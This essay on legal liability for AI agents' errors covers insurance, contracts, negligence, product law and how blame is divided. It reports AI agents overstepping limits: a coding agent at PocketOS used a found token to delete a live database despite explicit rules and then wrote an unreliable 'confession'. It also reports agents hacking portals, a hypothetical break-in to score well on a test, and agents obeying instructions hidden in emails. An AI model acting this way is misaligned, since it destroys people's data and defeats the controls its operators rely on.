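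A professional who signs off on work without properly reviewing it breaks the profession's rules, but usually nobody notices at first. A court clerk accepts a signed filing without asking how carefully the lawyer read it, and the judge learns of the problem only when someone looks up a citation. Penalties have not stopped the practice. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material that AI had invented. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, but lawyers were responsible for a large share. The count does not show how many lawyers checked their filings because they feared punishment.

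### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurers can influence how a company uses agents by refusing to cover some losses or attaching conditions to their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, a firm that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work.

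These exclusions apply whenever generative AI helped cause the harm, even if a person approved the output. If an agent sends customers a false and damaging statement about a competitor, the company loses its cover whether or not a clerk read the message first. An exclusion may make the company more cautious by increasing its loss from an error, but the company gets no extra cover for keeping a reviewer. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

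The exclusions would not matter much for a payment to a fraudster, because general liability policies do not normally cover money a company sends to the wrong account. Companies insure against that with crime or cyber policies. Some of these pay for fraudulent payment instructions only if the company confirmed new bank details through a separate channel, often by phoning a number already on file. This is the closest ordinary insurance comes to requiring a person for the invoice agent's work. A clerk who clicked "approve" without confirming the details would not meet this condition, and the company could lose its cover even though its records showed human approval.

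Some insurers sell cover for AI errors directly. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The same year, another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched a standard for auditing agents together with insurance for them. These products rely heavily on testing the system before insuring it. An insurer that trusts its tests has no obvious reason to require a person to approve every action, and it might charge less for an accurate agent with a limit on its payments than for a worse one with a tired supervisor. But this market is young, and insurers have few past claims from which to learn whether reviewers reduce losses.

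### What agent providers accept responsibility for

If an agent causes a loss, someone else has to bear it. American courts cannot order software to pay damages, so they have to attribute an autonomous payment to a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other legal person, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The companies involved can settle much of this by contract before any dispute, but their contracts generally do not bind an injured outsider.

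The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 left most of the risk with the customer. Both companies generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $100 a month on its invoice agent could recover at most $1,200 of a $4,200 loss, and only if it could show that the provider was liable. Both providers promised to defend business customers against certain claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property. That promise, called an indemnity, did not cover a payment to a fraudster. Customers also had to indemnify the provider against some claims arising from their own use, such as use that broke the provider's rules.

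Anthropic's terms also made the customer responsible for judging whether output suited its purpose, including where human review was appropriate. OpenAI's general terms of use required users to evaluate output, with human review as appropriate, before using or sharing it. Such a clause costs the provider nothing and doesn't require anyone to check that the customer has a competent reviewer. In a dispute, it lets the provider argue that the customer should have caught the error. A nominal reviewer gives the customer little protection against that argument, because the reviewer's approval shows that the customer had a chance to stop the payment.

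Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. IMDA advises deployers to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps in the contract leave them with more risk than they can tolerate. It also suggests limiting what the agent can do when the provider's product lacks adequate controls. For a small company that has to accept standard terms, this may be the only practical option.

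### When a reviewer mainly moves the loss

A company's liability for its agents' errors gives it a reason to keep a person in charge only if that person reduces the number of errors or the company's share of their cost.

Take the formula for when review is worth its cost, and let S be the part of the loss from a missed error that someone else bears because a person reviewed the action. For example, an insurer might pay only if a clerk had phoned the supplier, or a court might accept the clerk's approval as evidence that the company took reasonable care. Without a reviewer, the expected loss per action is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × (L − S), since she misses a share 1 − d of the errors and the company pays L − S for each. The difference is what the review is worth to the company:

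p × d × L + p × (1 − d) × S.

The first term is the value of the errors the clerk prevents. The second is the value of shifting the cost of the errors she misses to someone else, which grows as she misses more. In the earlier example, with 1 percent of payments wrong, a $4,200 loss from each and a 13.6 percent catch rate, prevention was worth $5.70 per review. If her approval also shifts $1,000 of each missed loss, that adds $8.64. Shifting losses becomes worth more than preventing them once S, the amount shifted per missed error, exceeds about $660. When an automatic check runs first and the clerk catches only an additional 0.57 percent of errors, that threshold is about $24.

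A company in this position has a good financial reason to keep a reviewer but little reason to help her catch more errors. Shifting the cost of errors to someone else saves the company money but does not reduce the total harm. The reviewer may also get the blame for errors she had little chance of noticing, even if she never has to pay for them.

If the company bears the whole loss either way, S is zero and this motive disappears. Liability then makes errors more expensive, so the company has a reason to prevent them by whatever method costs least. Suppose a new rule added $10,000 to the company's loss from each error. Each review by the clerk would be worth $13.60 more without an automatic check, but only 57 cents more with one already in place. If other safeguards were cheaper, the company could accept full liability and still let the agent run unattended.

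The developer of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors while selling it as a product that needs no clinician to interpret the image. Accepting liability probably made the autonomous system easier to sell, since a clinic might have been reluctant to buy it if its own doctors had to answer for a diagnosis that none of them had made.

Where a rule requires a reviewer regardless of results, the company will look for the cheapest person who satisfies the rule, unless someone tests how well she does the job. Someone who approved everything would satisfy a rule that required only a recorded approval. Article 26 sets conditions for the reviewer's training and authority, and Singapore's framework recommends checking her effectiveness.

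Evidence of how firms respond is thin and mixed. EY's survey suggests that some companies see good monitoring and recovery as a substitute for prior approval. The software company that He and colleagues studied let human review of its code decline, and nothing in the study suggests that its liability for faulty software had fallen. But many respondents to VentureBeat's August survey expected to keep human approval of production changes. Liability may be one reason, though they might equally distrust the agents or want to protect their customers.

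None of these studies compared similar companies under different liability rules, so they cannot show how much liability matters. The AI Act may provide a better test. If the new dates hold, Article 26 will apply from December 2027 to companies that use agents to screen job applicants, but mostly not to those that use agents to pay invoices. Researchers could plant harmless errors in both kinds of work before and after that date to see whether Article 26 leads companies to assign more reviewers, and whether those reviewers catch more of the errors.

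## Legal routes from an agent's error to someone who must pay

Software is not a legal person and owns nothing, so anyone harmed by an agent's error has to show why some person or company should pay.

Sometimes this takes no special argument. A company whose invoice agent pays a fraudster normally still owes its supplier, because paying a stranger does not settle a debt. (If the fraudster wrote from the supplier's own hacked mailbox, some American courts ask which of the two businesses was better placed to prevent the fraud.)

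An outsider with no contract has a harder time recovering a loss. Suppose the agent fails to match an invoice from a firm called Brandt, wrongly infers that Brandt is insolvent, and emails a warning to several other businesses, which cancel their orders with Brandt. The table lists the main routes such an outsider might try.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main defence | Effect of a human supervisor |
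|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The statement or contract came from the company's agent, and the ordinary conditions for a claim hold | Nobody could reasonably have relied on it | Small, since the company answers for it either way |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The company took reasonable care | Large, but it can help either side |
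| Product liability | A defective product caused a kind of harm that the law covers | The product was not defective, or nobody could have discovered the defect | Small, unless the supervisor is also the victim |
| Vicarious liability | Someone working for the company committed a wrong as part of the job | Software cannot commit a legal wrong | Large, because a careless supervisor is an employee |
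| Strict liability | The defendant ran something that the law treats as specially dangerous, and it caused the harm | AI agents are not in that category | None in principle |

### Statements and contracts made by software

Air Canada's chatbot made the best-known mistake of this kind. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of its site, ruled out claims after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

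Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false, that the airline was careless in making it, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, which probably weakened its defence. The decision does not bind other courts.

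German courts have reasoned in a similar way. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel held the operator of a business-information website responsible after its software wrongly announced that a company faced removal from the register for lack of assets, an error close to what happened to Brandt. The operator argued that no person had taken part in the automatic process, but the court held that it was responsible because it had chosen to publish that way. In June 2026 a German court treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own statements, for which a search engine usually has stronger duties than for text that other people wrote.

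None of these companies had a person checking each statement, and this did not protect them. A reviewer would have protected them only by catching the mistake.

Attribution only establishes whose statement it was, so the claimant still has to prove the rest of the claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia case, a radio host sued over ChatGPT output that falsely accused him of embezzlement. He lost, partly because the only person who read the accusation had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation. Brandt has a stronger case because the businesses that received the email believed it and cancelled their orders.

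American law allowed software to form binding contracts before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which forty-nine states have adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the Act's official commentary, whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results. The commentary also discusses the possibility that programs will learn from experience and act autonomously, and it leaves courts free to extend the definition of "electronic agent" to them. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

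If the invoice agent orders 400 office chairs instead of 40, the company has probably bought 400 chairs. Its best defence is that the seller knew, or should have known, the order was a mistake. The 1999 Act also lets an individual cancel after making a mistake while dealing with a company's software, if the software gave no chance to correct it, but gives the company no such right when its own software makes the mistake.

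### Why the law of human agents fits only in part

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the leading American summary of agency law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense, like an estate agent or a purchasing manager. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), still finds the comparison with human agents useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal, has wide discretion and may not be loyal. But he doubts that the usual remedies will work, because the incentives, monitoring and threat of enforcement that principals use to control human agents may do little to control software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

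Authority is one concept that is hard to apply to software. A human agent has the authority that she reasonably believes her principal has given her. Software has written instructions and technical permissions, which can conflict. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform required no confirmation. A manager would say that an employee who did this had exceeded her authority, but it is less clear what that would mean for a program that did only what its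 access allowed.

The legal doctrine of apparent authority partly protects outsiders. If a company leads others to believe that someone can act for it, they can usually hold the company to what that person agrees to. For example, a supplier who receives an order from the company's official purchasing address does not need to know the agent's undisclosed spending limit. But apparent authority depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe, and people have little experience of what companies let their AI agents do.

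Some claims depend on what a company knew, and the law generally treats a company as knowing what its human agents learn in their work. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 could not profit from an obvious mistake. Because the program followed fixed rules and had no knowledge of its own, the majority considered what its programmer had known or expected between writing it and the trades. He had not foreseen this situation, and Quoine lost.

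If a clerk accepts an offer of a €400 pump for €4, her company may lose the bargain because she knew the price was a mistake. If an unattended program accepts, the company may keep the bargain because nobody there knew. An AI agent falls somewhere in between, since it might write in its log that the price looks wrong. Courts have not settled whether a company "knows" what its agent wrote in a log that nobody read.

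Human agents also owe loyalty. A purchasing manager who takes a bribe can lose her job and have to repay the money. An AI agent can favour its developer's business partners, or follow instructions hidden in a supplier's email, but it has no salary or career to lose. Raji and Bashir note that it can be unclear whom the agent is acting for. A draft American bill, summarised by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), would require a consumer agent with access to someone's email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary must put the other person's interests first. In practice, such a rule would have to bind the company that supplies the agent, and somebody would have to decide which product designs count as disloyal.

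A human agent who exceeds her authority may also have to compensate the outsider she misled. When the agent is software, Brandt has no such person to sue.

### How much care a company owes

Negligence covers many kinds of error, but the claimant must prove more than under attribution. Brandt must show that the company owed it a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would do, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

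In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is nearly the same as the formula for when human review is worth its cost, p × d × L > c, except that a court includes in L the losses of everyone to whom the company owed a duty.

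Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's emails about other businesses contains a false claim, each false claim costs its victim $50,000, and a review costs $3. If a reviewer with all the relevant facts catches 76 percent of errors, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best prompt, she prevents an average loss of $38 per email. By Hand's test, the company is careless if it skips this review, even if no victim has ever sued and the review saves the company nothing. If an automatic check already reads the emails and the reviewer catches only an additional 0.57 percent of errors, she prevents an average loss of 29 cents per email, and the company can skip her review under the same test. It might still have to take a cheaper precaution, such as blocking the agent from writing to outsiders about other companies' finances.

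Courts seldom do this arithmetic. They ask what a reasonable company would have done, and look at industry practice, the developer's instructions and official advice. A careful company might test an agent on the task and find out how it fails before choosing it, and would limit its access when setting it up. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives the example of a sales team that tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent merges two records that were not duplicates. The developer may be responsible for faulty merging logic, but the team gave the agent write access without a review step and never tested the instruction.

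A supervisor can help either side's case. If the company trained a clerk to check the agent's work, gave her enough time and measured how many errors she caught, it has good evidence that it took care. If she approved 200 emails an hour, the claimant can argue that the company knew review was needed and provided only the appearance of it. Having no reviewer is not careless if the company used other safeguards that worked as well.

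### Foreseeing what an unpredictable system will do

The developer or deployer of an agent may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. In one sense this is often true, because nobody can test how a model responds to every possible prompt. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, calculates that a single full-length prompt to GPT-4, an old model, could take about 10^640,000 different forms.

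Negligence law normally requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Few people would have predicted that PocketOS's agent would look for a token in an unrelated file, but it was much easier to predict that a coding agent might delete something important if it could reach a credential that allowed it. An error rate can also be predictable even when individual errors are not. Hilbert cites a meta-analysis of 151 algorithm audits in which about 8 to 10 percent of recommendations were potentially harmful. That percentage does not apply to agents that take actions, because the audits covered recommendation systems, but a deployer could measure its own agent's error rate in the same way.

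Hilbert goes further and argues that human intention runs through every stage of machine learning. People choose what the system optimises, select its training data and decide where to deploy it, and a user gives it a task. He thinks courts should trace these choices and grade each person's responsibility by how specific the intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI's acts have no human source. It helps less with Brandt's case, because neither the developer who trained a model to predict text nor the manager who told it to process invoices had any specific intention about Brandt. Their responsibility then depends almost entirely on foreseeability, and if courts define the harm as loosely as "the agent might make a mistake", every error becomes foreseeable and the test no longer limits anyone's liability.

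Claims that require actual intent are harder to bring over an agent's error. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that American hacking laws are badly suited to agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. If a company told its agent only to score well on a test, and the agent broke into another firm's servers to do so, the victim might struggle to show that any person intended the access. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging an AI's conduct by objective standards instead, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible when it falls short.

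Even where negligence law applies, many courts refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, partly because such losses can spread without limit. There are exceptions, including some for careless statements, but Brandt would probably do better to sue over the false statement itself, through defamation or a related claim.

Claims are also hard to prove because the company holds the logs and the developer holds the model. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs negligence claims in Europe.

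### Defective agents in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. It treats software as a product and, as Hennis explains, counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer. A company that only connects a standard agent to its accounts would usually remain a deployer, so the victim would have to pursue it by another route.

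A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A single bad result does not prove a defect, since people may not be entitled to expect an agent that never errs. But a court could well find an agent defective if it deletes files without confirmation, or if its safety depends on users reading hundreds of prompts that the developer knows they click through.

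The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and the directive makes this easier in two ways. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume some facts in the claimant's favour:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
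- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence. It can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict that defence. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

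These rules would help a family whose home agent wiped their photographs, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It also covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. It would not help Brandt, because only individuals can claim and it does not cover purely financial losses. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim in themselves, and property used only for work is excluded. Hennis's sales team could not claim for its lost customer history either. Errors in most of the work that companies now give agents, such as programming, finance and correspondence, cause losses that the directive excludes.

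Supervision by a third party makes little difference to what the manufacturer owes. If a defect and a third party's carelessness both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, so it cannot pay less because a clinic's employee should have noticed the fault. It may owe less, or nothing, if the victim was careless. A person who approves her own agent's actions therefore risks losing compensation if she carelessly misses a fault, while a bystander with no role in supervising the agent does not run that risk.

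EU member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive against a private company there until the country transposes it. A court would have to apply the older national law, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the new rules.

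### Product claims in American courts

The United States has no equivalent statute, and product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For an agent, the alternative might be a confirmation step before it deletes data. US product liability law also usually excludes purely financial losses.

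Courts have long disagreed on whether software counts as a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, moved the law towards treating it as one. The judge let product claims go ahead and, as Hilbert reports, was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. If she had, the First Amendment's protection of free expression might have blocked much of the case. The parties later settled, so no jury decided it.

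Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields American internet companies from liability for content that others provide. Hilbert describes two cases that narrow this protection. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were its own expression, and in *K.G.M. v. Meta* a California judge distinguished publishing decisions from product design decisions. Appeals courts still disagree on the point. The protection looks weaker still for an AI agent, since the software writes the email itself and nobody else supplied the false claim about Brandt. But these cases concerned social media and a companion chatbot, and a payment or a deleted database raises no question of speech.

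### Agents as employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a legal wrong that an employee commits as part of her job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised her well. Anat Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) for extending this rule to AI by analogy.

Brandt's case shows the appeal of extending vicarious liability to AI agents. If a clerk had carelessly sent the false warning, Brandt could claim from the company by proving only that the clerk was careless at work. When software sends the same email, Brandt has to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the software. A company can therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an agent, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. Extending vicarious liability would remove that advantage. It would also place the loss on the business that profits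 from the agent and can adjust its use.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody else, but software has no legal duties to breach, so courts would have to invent a standard for it. Ryan Abbott suggests one in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Where a computer does a person's job, he would judge its act as if a person had done it, and once computers are clearly safer than people, he would hold people to the computer's standard. This approach works reasonably well for an email that no careful clerk would have sent, but less well for mistakes that no person would make or tasks that no person could do at the same speed.

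It is also unclear who the employer would be. The deployer gives the agent its tasks, but the developer shaped its general behaviour and can change that behaviour for every customer at once. Hilbert thinks agency law suits the deployer well but is uncertain whether it reaches the company that trained the model. Unlike an agent, an employee also has a reason to be careful, because she can lose her job or her reputation.

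Existing law offers a partial way around these problems when a person supervises the agent. If a clerk carelessly approved the email about Brandt, the company is vicariously liable because she is an employee who made a mistake at work. A human in the loop can therefore make the company easier to sue, contrary to the idea that companies keep supervisors as protection. But the claim succeeds only if the clerk was careless, and a court may hesitate to find that she was if most people would have missed the error.

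### Agents as dangerous animals

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if nobody did anything wrong. In common-law countries, the keeper of a tiger is traditionally liable for any harm it does, however strong the cage. A dog's owner was traditionally strictly liable only if she knew that her dog was unusually dangerous. Some writers think AI agents are comparable to animals because they act without instructions for each step, and their keepers can confine them but not fully predict them. If the dog rule applied to AI agents, a deployer would become strictly liable once it knew that its agent had, for example, sent false warnings before.

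The economic argument for strict liability concerns how much a company uses its agents, as well as how carefully. Suppose that after every sensible precaution, each message still causes outsiders an average loss of 50 cents, and the company gains 30 cents by sending it. Under negligence, the company owes nothing because it took reasonable care, so it sends as many messages as it can, each causing an average net loss of 20 cents. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the 50 cents and would stop. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Steven Shavell, 1980) sets out the general point. Strict liability would also mean that victims no longer had to prove what went wrong inside a model.

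American courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to ordinary office agents. They reserve it for activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and that most people do not engage in. Scheduling meetings is common and not highly dangerous. A rule that covered all agents would put calendar assistants under the same kind of liability as wild animals, while a narrower rule would need a list of dangerous uses that someone kept up to date. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, but the EU never adopted it. Strict liability could also put agents at an unfair disadvantage to other methods. If an agent makes half as many errors as a clerk, but its user pays for all of them while the clerk's employer pays only for careless ones, companies may keep the more harmful method because it is cheaper.

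Supervising an agent is no defence to strict liability. Supervision would still pay for itself if it prevented enough harm, so a company would choose between people and software by comparing their results.

### When the vendor is the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* uses agency law differently. The alleged agent is Workday, a company whose software employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the system and says he was turned down every time because its algorithms discriminated. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

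American employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. Workday argued that it only sold software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying each employer's criteria mechanically. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim as a group.

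Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must also face claims under California law, which the judge refused to dismiss in June (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, she had called the company's argument against applying its home state's law "odd", since it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. These rulings mean only that the claims can proceed, though Hilbert writes as if the case had already established liability. Workday denies discriminating, and Mobley still has to prove that the software did what he alleges.

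If he wins, applicants could sue a single vendor instead of a hundred employers, and the vendor would have a strong reason to test its product for bias. The theory depends on delegation, so human review matters more here than on most other routes. A vendor's defence would be weak if employers' staff almost always followed its recommendations, even though a person formally made each decision, and stronger if they assessed every applicant themselves and used its scores as one input.

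### Blaming the software

Defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot answer any of these claims by arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 has barred that defense since January 2026.

The statute does not create a new right to compensation or make anyone strictly liable. Brandt would still have to prove every element of its claim, and the company could still present evidence that it took reasonable care, that the email did not cause the cancelled orders, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault. The hard cases will involve foreseeability, because a company can no longer argue in its defence that the agent acted on its own but can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a lawyer can describe the same facts either way. The second argument at least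 directs the court to what the company knew, tested and restricted. The statute treats supervised and unsupervised agents alike, so a company gains nothing under it by removing the supervisor.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, takes a similar position. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. In his answer, quoted in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), Ferguson said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". He said that in many cases where companies had announced that an agent broke loose, the audit trails showed that the agent had followed someone's instructions. He compared agents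 to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

The comparison to a hammer works for an agent that follows a harmful instruction. But PocketOS's agent broke its instructions, as Brinsa points out, which a hammer cannot do. The company can still be responsible for leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach, but that argument is about carelessness with access, and the audit trail would not show that anyone ordered the deletion.

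Ferguson also takes a narrower view of developers' liability than his remarks in Austin might suggest. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. According to Brinsa's summary of Ferguson's position, the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. On this view, the developer of a general-purpose agent would seldom be liable for what a customer told the agent to do, but this defence would not cover instructions given by the developer's own staff.

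The FTC is now examining that second situation. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that on 30 September a senior official announced plans to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, after OpenAI's agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, so even a successful FTC case might not help a business like Brandt.

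## How blame is divided between the supervisor, the deploying company and the developer

Several companies usually contribute to an agent's error, and each can point to another that could have prevented it by choosing differently. Courts have methods for dividing the damages when they find more than one company liable. Customers, employers and journalists also divide blame, often within a day and with much less evidence.

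### The deletion at PocketOS

The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is a useful case because both the company and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and deleted the storage volume at Railway.

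Crane had created the access token only to add and remove web domains. The backups stored in the same volume appeared to have been deleted along with the live database, and PocketOS's most recent other copy was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at car rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental businesses rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

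*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the same sequence of events but differs on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could create tokens limited to a workspace or a project, though he concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. Crane also feared that the data was permanently lost, but Railway restored the database from off-site copies it kept for disasters. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back, while The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. Railway knew best what it had restored, but neither Railway's account nor Crane's is neutral, because Railway had customers to reassure and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote.

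Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession" that it had broken its rules. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation that may not describe what led to the action. One rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Another instruction, not to guess, fits better, but the written rules were less explicit about this kind of deletion than the confession suggests.

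### Who could have prevented it

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Which party that is depends on what each one knew and could change.

| Party | Its choices | What it knew | A precaution within its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, the cloud provider | Let one request delete a volume immediately | What the token allowed, and that nobody could undo the deletion | Delay deletions so that customers can reverse them |
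| PocketOS, the deployer | Used the agent, left the token in a file it could read, and kept no recent copy elsewhere | Which data mattered but, Crane says, not what the token allowed | Copy the database to another provider every night |
| Cursor, the agent's maker | Supplied an agent that could send the request without a person's approval | That its agents had sometimes ignored instructions | Block deletions outside the project, or ask first |
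| Anthropic, the model's developer | Trained and sold the model | How the model behaved in tests, but nothing about PocketOS's files | Train the model to ask before deleting anything it did not create |

Railway's precaution looks the easiest to take. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API on 1 May, a week after the incident. The delay protects every customer from faulty scripts as well as agents, and only Railway could introduce it. Railway had reason to reconsider immediate API deletions because it was already encouraging people to connect agents to its platform, though it could answer that its customers' automated tools relied on requests taking effect at once.

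PocketOS could have limited the damage by keeping a nightly copy elsewhere, which would also have protected it if Railway had gone out of business. Crane argues that Railway's "backups" were not real backups because they sat in the same volume as the data. That is a fair criticism, but Railway's documentation disclosed that wiping a volume deleted them. He has a better excuse for the token, since it is hard to guard against a power you do not know it has. Whatever its share of the blame, PocketOS owed the rental businesses an explanation and a repair, because they were its customers.

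Cursor and Anthropic knew the most about how agents behave but the least about PocketOS. Crane's complaint about Cursor is strongest on marketing, because Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, and a customer who believes this may take fewer precautions. A better-trained model would make such deletions rarer for everyone, but no developer can promise that they will never happen.

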